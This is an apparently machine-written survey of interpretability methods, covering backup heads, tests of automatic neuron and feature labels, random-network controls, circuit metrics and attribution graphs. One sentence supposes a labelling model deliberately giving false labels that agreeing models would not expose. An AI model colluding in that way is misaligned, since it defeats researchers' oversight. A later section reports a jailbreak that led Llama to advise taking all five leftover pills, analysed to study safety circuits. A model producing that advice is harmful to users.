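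Backup heads are the remaining part of the explanation for self-repair. Self-repair does not require dropout, because it also occurs in Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda favour a more general idea, which they call iterative inference. In their account, several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal never appears, and a later head does the task.

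The name movers fit this account. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when no heads have been removed. They also start copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the main name movers read. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one task and may be a poor label for them in general. Also consistent with this account, some heads contribute less when a researcher adds the heads' own output to their input, as if the task were already done.

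However, Rushing and Nanda noticed that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups. They suggest that these jobs may be so basic that the model always relies on particular heads for them. It is also unclear why training would produce backups, since a model in normal use never loses a head. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that still work without it.

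### Are heads still worth labelling?

One reading is that heads are useful units because some of them are sharply specialised. He and colleagues measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest scored 0.89. About half of Lorsa's units also come mainly from a single head. Lorsa works nearly as well with the original heads' QK parts frozen as when it learns its own, failing to explain 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output rather than about 11.3%. The model's own heads therefore already attend to most of the places that the replacement units need.

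On the other reading, heads are the wrong units. Supporters of this view can cite the other half of Lorsa's units, the extra features that Jermyn and colleagues needed when each feature had only one head, and the jobs that seem to extend over two layers. Zhengfu He and colleagues also say that the inspection of GPT-2 small left more than 90% of its heads uninterpreted. This overstates the result, since a head with several jobs can still be interpretable.

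The evidence for sharing is fairly strong, but most of it is statistical and based on how well different replacements fit. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect attention superposition but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several were viewed together. Heads that jointly track the length of a line don't qualify, because each is understandable on its own. Until someone finds such a case, researchers have good reason to check a head's label against the heads around it, but not to give up labelling heads.

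## How can one tell whether a description is true?

Researchers have to judge a description by what it predicts, because they can't look up what a head or neuron does. Some descriptions are too vague to be proved wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether the neuron should be active on question marks. A researcher has to decide what such a label covers before testing it.

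### Does the label fit the examples?

The weakest test is to read the texts that most activate a component and check that the label fits them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this test can fail badly. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each source, they listed the ten sentences that most activated a given unit in the last layer.

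On the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences opened with a date and described an event. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists of top sentences would have supported a confident label.

The team then annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from single units, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Sets from random directions in the activation space showed patterns just as often as those from single units, at 82%.

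This is partly because each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to share a theme, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

These units are coordinates of BERT's output vector, which are poor candidates for a label, so MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion, but the sampling problem applies to every kind of component. Neo and colleagues argue that their explanations of heads may avoid it because they used The Pile, a mixture of many datasets, and each set of texts came from at least two of them. That helps, but two may be too few, since a third dataset changed the apparent meaning of unit 221 again.

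### Do several explainers agree?

Another option is to ask several language models for a label and trust the labels they agree on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool around this idea and tried it on 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, using Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as explainers.

To measure agreement, the tool splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote p phrases, each one has weight 1/p. With three explainers, a group's score is

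(number of explainers in the group − 1)/2 × total weight of its phrases,

and the consensus score is the sum of the group scores divided by three. Suppose one explainer writes "missing things", another "absence" and "legal terms", and another "lack of something" and "formal style". The group about absence has a total weight of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 and includes all three explainers, so it scores 2. The other phrases stand alone and score 0, which gives a consensus of 2/3, or 0.67. If the last explainer had not mentioned a lack, the consensus would have been only 0.25.

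Checking whether three explainers agree works well if they make independent mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time, all three are wrong together in only 0.8% of cases, and they would still have to choose the same wrong answer to agree. But if their mistakes have a common cause, all three could be wrong in up to 20% of cases, and their agreement would make a wrong label look reliable. A common cause is likely because the models learned from similar text and see similar examples. GPT-4 could not recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases, and another explainer looking for a shared topic might fail in the same way.

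Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree on a label because they share biases. So they also show how well each label predicts the feature's activity, and have a person judge a small set of features before a classifier sorts the rest. But Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote one of the labels, also calculates two of the three prediction scores. A labelling model might also deliberately give a false label, and agreement would not reveal this if the other models did the same.

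### Detection and fuzzing

A stronger test is whether the label predicts activity on new text. OpenAI's simulation score tests predictions of the activity value at every token, which takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions.

In *detection*, a language model reads the label and five short texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. The researchers used 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

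Detection and fuzzing each miss a kind of wrong label that the other tends to catch. Suppose a feature is active only on commas in legal texts. The label "legal texts" does well on detection because it picks out the right texts, even though it doesn't mention commas. The label "commas" does well on fuzzing because it picks out the right tokens, even though the feature is inactive on most commas.

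Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is often active on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because almost any text contains a verb of this kind.

Both tests can pass a label that is too broad. If a feature is active on "bank" only when the word refers to a river, the label "the word *bank*" will probably still score well on both, because the inactive texts are a random sample and few of them will contain the word. A better test would include texts that use "bank" in the financial sense. The researchers suggest finding such texts by looking at similar features.

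People rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection are therefore about as good as simulation by this standard. With Llama 3.1 70B, they cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

The results are less encouraging for neurons than for SAE features:

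| What the label describes | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Features of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random labels for features | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A neuron counts as active here only if it is among the 32 most active at that token. The Llama neuron labels hardly beat random ones. Choi and colleagues reported much better-looking results for their labels of the same model, but they chose the best of 25 attempts per neuron and scored the labels largely on the strongest activations.

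Scores from separate projects are hard to compare because their methods differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores. A low score can also mean that the feature has no simple meaning, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts the tests to work without labels, although the adapted tests can't show whether a particular label is true.

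### When activations are rare

Even a label that passes detection and fuzzing can be wrong most of the times it predicts activity. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in a thousand, and its label catches 90% of those tokens but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million tokens, we would see:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label predicts activity | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
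| Label predicts no activity | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label is right in 900 of the 10,890 cases where it predicts activity, or about 8%. On a balanced test with 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the same label would flag 90 of the active ones and one of the inactive ones. Its accuracy would be 94.5%, and 99% of its positive predictions would be correct.

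The low activation rate of the neuron in this example is not unusual. Paulo and colleagues report that most of their SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. At a rate of 0.1%, a label could wrongly flag only 0.09% of inactive tokens and still be right about half of the tokens it flags. A test with 100 inactive tokens can't measure such a small error rate, because even a label that wrongly flags 1% of inactive tokens would make no errors on them 37% of the time.

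This problem matters more to someone who uses the label to find where a neuron is active than to someone who only wants to know roughly what it responds to. One solution is to test the label on a very large sample of ordinary text. Another is to take words that the label covers and check whether the component is active on them.

### Testing OpenAI's best labels

Huang and colleagues took the second approach. They sampled 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, among the best that OpenAI produced. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers those tokens.

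The neurons were inactive on 36% of the words their labels covered (a precision of 0.64), and the labels missed 50% of the tokens that activated the neurons (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for random labels, so the real labels do contain information. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

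The test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero. But the simulation scores did not even help identify the better labels in this group, as their correlation with the F1 scores was −0.1.

A wrong label can get a high simulation score because the excerpts used for scoring may not include the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the random excerpts fail to reveal the mistake about 95% of the time.

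### The same scores from a random network

A label can also be accurate without describing anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the usual methods to networks with random weights. This may be the most important control in the field, because a random network has no learned functions to describe.

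They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so that no token has a consistent embedding

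For each version, they trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the smallest models, labels from random networks scored noticeably lower than labels from trained ones. An earlier study by Anthropic had also found a clear difference in one-layer models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these scores on large models. In Pythia 6.9B, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5.

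Heap and colleagues also publish details for randomly chosen features. Averaging ten features per version, two from each of five layers of Pythia 6.9B, gives:

| Version | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0, 4 and 8 | Token entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

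Ten features are too few to measure the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 reliably, but they show that features of a random network can score high. The random network's highest score in this sample was 0.969, for a feature that is active on the word "record".

That label is true, since the feature is active on "record". A random network gives the same token a similar vector each time, and an SAE can find that vector. More generally, suppose an input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, in which the same few features are active but point in new directions. The random layers pass on structure that was already in the text.

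Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, shows what training adds. It is near zero when almost all the activation is on one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, where features responded to topics or kinds of phrase, but not in the random versions. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

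Some high-scoring labels were also poor. In the trained model, a feature described as words starting with "Re", "often indicating repetition, return, or renewal", scored 0.961, but all five of its published examples are names such as Kreber and Kreikas. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot show that SAEs have found learned computations, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

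### Random parts in the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the directions used to rebuild the activations. The paper tested three versions. Two fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

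Labels for features in Gemma 2 2B were tested on 50 texts that activate a feature and 50 that do not. Labels from the soft-frozen SAE were right 87% of the time (88% elsewhere in the paper), compared with 90% for a normal SAE. The soft-frozen SAE also edited facts, such as which country a city is in, about as well as the normal one (0.73 versus 0.72).

However, "soft-frozen" directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, was also free to learn. High label scores are therefore not so surprising here.

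The version with a random encoder is the stricter control for labels about when a feature is active, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. Its editing score was 0.63, and the version with a fully random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. Paulo and colleagues had tested a completely untrained SAE, whose labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.55. The scores can therefore detect a dictionary that is completely random, but not one that has learned only part of what it should.

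Korznikov and colleagues found the same weakness in artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the frequent ones, although all four explained 71% of the variation in the data. Labelling everything those three SAEs learned would therefore have missed most of the features in the data. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

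In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The tests checked how much each measure varies when repeated, whether it agrees with known answers on artificial data, and whether it can distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them to evaluate SAEs.

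### Does the label predict an intervention?

To test what depends on a component, a researcher has to change it and compare the result with what the label predicts.

Paulo and colleagues' *intervention scoring* does this for labels of what a feature makes the model write. They increase the feature's activation while Gemma 2 9B continues a text, and ask whether the new text makes the label easier to guess. The score is the average of

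log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text),

where a scoring model supplies the probabilities. If "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.08 after the changed text, this example contributes log 4, or about 1.39. One feature in layer 32 does promote words about reputation, although its activity-based label scored only 0.6 on detection.

The change has to be equally strong for every feature compared, because a strong enough change can make a model repeat one word, which is very easy to label. The researchers therefore adjusted each change until it had the same overall effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. At equal strength, real features scored higher than random directions, and real labels scored higher than labels from other features.

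A label can pass an intervention test without describing the feature's normal role. The model may rarely activate the feature as strongly as the researchers did, and other components may usually cancel its effect. The test also doesn't check when the feature is active. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so passing one test is no reason to expect a label to pass the other.

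Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with values that occur naturally. For example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" with selected neurons' activations taken from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. Other tasks involved verb tenses, unit conversion and capital cities.

For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently OpenAI's labels linked them to the concept. They replaced the top few per cent and compared the results with those from replacing the same number of random neurons. The neurons chosen by label did better than random ones only for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did far better than either.

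The comparison with correlated neurons shows that some neurons in these layers do affect the answers and that the labels did not identify them. But that comparison concerns groups of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. A label could therefore be right about a neuron's small contribution and still fail this test.

### Testing a head's label

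A sound test of a head's label needs text the explainer has not seen, a matched random control, and an intervention whose result the label predicts. Suppose an explainer reads news articles and concludes that a head "completes surnames", meaning that when a first name reappears, the head attends to the surname that followed it earlier and raises that surname's score. Another possible label is that the head continues any repeated pair of words, as an induction head would.

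The new text should come from several sources, and should include cases on which the two labels disagree:

| Text | "Completes surnames" predicts that removing the head | "Continues any repeated pair" predicts that removing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace … Ada | lowers "Lovelace" | lowers "Lovelace" |
| blue lamp … blue | changes little | lowers "lamp" |
| Ada Lovelace … Eve | changes little | changes little |

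If removing the head lowers the model's prediction of "lamp" as much as its prediction of "Lovelace", the surname label is too narrow, even if it scored perfectly on the news articles. The texts must be sorted into rows according to the label. Neo and colleagues instead sorted their texts by whether the head was active, so their ablations did not test GPT-4's explanations.

As controls, the researcher can remove other heads from the same layer with similarly large outputs, and repeat the test with labels from other heads. If the label came from an automatic pipeline, the researcher should also run the whole pipeline on a copy of the model with random weights. Elhelo and Geva used a similar control, scoring random matrices alongside real heads.

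If nothing changes when the head is removed, the label could still be right, because self-repair may have hidden the head's effect. The researcher should also measure what the head itself adds to the score for "Lovelace", and redirect the head's attention to another surname to see whether the model then favours that one.

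## Do labels for the parts add up to an account of one behaviour?

Even if every component of a model had a label that passed these tests, the labels would not explain how the model reached a particular answer. An explanation also has to identify which components took part and what they passed to each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says the reason for studying circuits is that describing features one at a time leaves out the interactions that produce many behaviours.

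### Faithfulness and completeness

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that a few components carry out a behaviour and that the rest hardly matter. Researchers test both halves of the claim by ablation. Let m be the average difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. They measure it with the whole model running, m(M), with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(C), with only the circuit ablated, m(C̄), and with everything ablated, m(∅). Then

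faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing should be left of the behaviour once the circuit is gone. Here is an invented case:

| What runs normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 5.0 |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 |
| Everything except the circuit | 4.2 |
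| Nothing | 1.0 |

Faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, which looks good, but completeness is 3.2/4 = 0.8, which is bad because it should be low. The circuit can do nearly all of the task alone, but so can the rest of the model without it, as happens when a model has backup heads. Labels for this circuit would describe one way of getting the answer and miss at least one other.

### Subject and verb in 200 neurons

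In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these two scores to find out how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for a simple behaviour, subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

They ranked the neurons by attribution. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the gradient, which estimates how much the logit difference changes per unit of activation. To make the gradient less noisy, they treated the model's nonlinear steps, including the attention weights, as constants. They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified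 model on 40 new pairs.

A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons brought both scores close to perfect. Circuits of SAE features needed about as many units. This is surprising because many researchers had assumed that single neurons are too polysemantic to form small circuits. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are poor candidates for labelling. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times as large.

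However, this result shows only that the 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural when the rest of the sentence processing is left in place. The researchers ablated the other neurons but no attention heads. They also replaced the ablated neurons' activations with averages, which preserve whatever is the same in all the test sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

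The connections between neurons are also far less sparse than the neurons. When the team started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and kept only the strongest connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. A diagram with that many arrows would be too large for a person to read, even though someone could read 200 labels in an afternoon.

### From Dallas to Austin

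The best-known attempt to turn such a diagram into an explanation concerns the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could have memorised the answer, "Austin", or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

The researchers used a transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features, and drew an attribution graph of the features active on the prompt. Each feature is a node, and an arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributed to the second. In the simplest case, this contribution is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its output vector with the second feature's input vector. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the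 dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2. The graph also has "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret.

The researchers removed the weakest nodes and arrows, labelled each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it, and merged features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". The model uses a shortcut alongside these steps.

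The labels lead to predictions that could have failed. Suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" but not "say a capital", and the model should name the capital of some other state. Suppressing "say a capital" should make the model continue with something that isn't a capital. Both predictions held. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before running these tests.

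This is good evidence that the model represents the state Dallas is in on the way to the answer. The changes in the answer are stronger evidence than the changes inside the model, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees that some of the internal changes will agree with the graph. But the Dallas prompt is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

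#### The same steps in neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the study with ordinary neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution. They used Transluce's automatic labels to pick out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, then sorted these into six groups much like Anthropic's. To steer a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer.

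Transluce's label for neuron 8079 in layer 23 describes the word "is" in text about state capitals. Like Transluce's other labels, it covers only when the neuron is active. The researchers inferred from the neuron's place in the circuit that it pushes the model to name a capital. They tested this by steering the neuron alone on 50 similar questions, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

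The agreement between two models is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for. Someone choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by their labels has a good chance of finding a few that mention Texas or capitals. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the match between the groups, but they provide no evidence about the other 234 neurons.

### Can a language model read the graph?

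Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *ADAG*, by the same team as the neuron study, automates the annotation. It doesn't group neurons by the texts that activate them, because those texts may not show what matters.

An explainer usually sees a short excerpt around the token where a neuron is active. To check whether this is enough, the team traced the activations of 128 neurons per layer back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation came from tokens further back. Early neurons can also affect predictions at later tokens. In over half of cases, the neuron in the model's first MLP layer that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

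*ADAG* therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile with two parts. One lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer. To group neurons that are similar in both parts, the method measures the similarity of each part, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. If two neurons both depend on "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the similarities might be 0.9 and −0.8, which give 0. An ordinary average would give 0.05, and other methods of this kind put more neurons with opposite effects in the same group.

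#### Labels from a model and from a person

To test the labelling step alone, the team took eight groups that people had already put together for the Dallas question. An expert and a language model each described the groups from the same evidence, and simulators scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the profiles:

| What the label describes | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens that matter | 0.779 | 0.774 |
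| Answers promoted or suppressed | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On inputs, the language model and the expert nearly tied, although the model did much worse on "say Austin" (0.437 against 0.665). The model's lead on outputs is partly due to rules that favoured it. It got 20 attempts per group, and only the best one counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions, and it may well predict better from its own wording than from the expert's.

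The team then ran the whole pipeline with 64 groups. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both effects are in the direction the labels suggest. But "Austin" was still the top answer without the "Dallas Texas" neurons, so either other groups also carry information about the state or the model has a shortcut here too. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off one at a time.

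#### Labels that point the wrong way

Dallas is an easy test for an automatic method, because everyone knows the answer. *ADAG* also analysed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In this one, an impatient user with five leftover pills asks for advice, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. It gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. The team switched off or doubled groups of neurons and generated 50 responses each time:

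| Label | Harmful advice, group off | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, since harmful advice becomes much more common without it. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, whose large effect would have been hard to guess. The last two labels are misleading. Someone who read "medication safety deflection" would expect more harmful advice without that group, but there was none. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful advice instead of reducing it.

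The labels summarise what the neurons contribute on unmodified prompts, and setting a whole group to zero is a large change that can have other effects. Even so, someone who trusted the labels and wanted to make the model safer would have strengthened one of these groups and weakened the other, and both changes would have made the model less safe.

#### Grouping by description alone

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a much simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph, then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

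They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the method produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed the relevant features in two cases, and in the remaining one the pruned graph contained none. Finding "Texas" this way is fairly easy, since GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and the likely answers and can infer the state from "Dallas". Steering is a better check. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it, including on questions Gemma had got wrong.

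On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the researchers asked a language model to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test may favour the automatic groups, because the model saw the same feature descriptions that GPT-5 mini had used to form them, while a person may group features by their role in the graph. When the task was to recognise texts that activate the group's features, the success rates for the two kinds of group were nearly equal, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

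The method ignores where a feature is active, which layer it is in and what it connects to, so its output is closer to a list of parts than to a mechanism. For sums, where the mechanism depends on details such as last digits, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. It helped them select ten graphs for review from 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, and they found two of the ten interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, but it had no causal tests when it appeared.

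### Using the circuit to write the label

A circuit can also help explain its parts. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the connections of transcoder features to label them. Its WeightLens method finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to a feature. It keeps a token only if the feature activates when the model reads that token. WeightLens needs no explainer, but it works only for features that don't depend on context. It found a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

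For the others, CircuitLens traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads and hides the rest of the text from the explainer. One Gemma feature was active on many things with no obvious link. The contributing tokens showed that each thing had either been mentioned earlier or followed a word like "the", "this" or "former", so the feature seems to track references to something already known. Another feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to make the model produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

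The labels did well on tests of when a feature is active. But like labels from other methods, they did badly when the researchers steered a single feature and checked whether the output changed as described. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits. The Dallas experiments fit that suggestion, although one neuron was sometimes enough in those experiments.

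### Why did the head attend there?

These attribution graphs all treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. For some prompts, that is the main thing that needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong arrow from "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that token.

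Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They expand a head's raw attention score into one term for each pair of features, as Friedman and colleagues did to derive their rules, and list the largest terms for the prompt, which they call QK attributions. They also calculate what share of each arrow in the graph comes from each head. A head's share is large if it attends strongly to the source token and its OV part turns the source feature into the target feature.

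At the second "Aunt", the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general, and especially to tokens with a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. Earlier heads put that feature on "Sally" by attending from it back to the first "Aunt". When the researchers removed the feature from what the later heads could match on, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads took over. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

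The same approach explained how the model finds the opposite of "petit" in French. The heads matched an "opposite" feature at the current token, and without that feature the model began to output synonyms such as "faible". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature.

QK attributions explain a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens, as when "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The method provides the terms for every token, but a person has to find which of the other tokens matter. Kamath and colleagues also warn that they label heads by their role on the prompt being studied, and that they expect most heads to have other roles elsewhere. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) approach the same question differently in *Decomposing Query-Key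 Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

### One head, two circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include the competition between tokens. Their method, ACC++, builds on the finding that a head's singular vectors often match features. For a head that attends strongly to some token, it works as follows:

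1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight itself, after the softmax.
3. Remove candidates, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
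4. Repeat for the heads that sent these signals.

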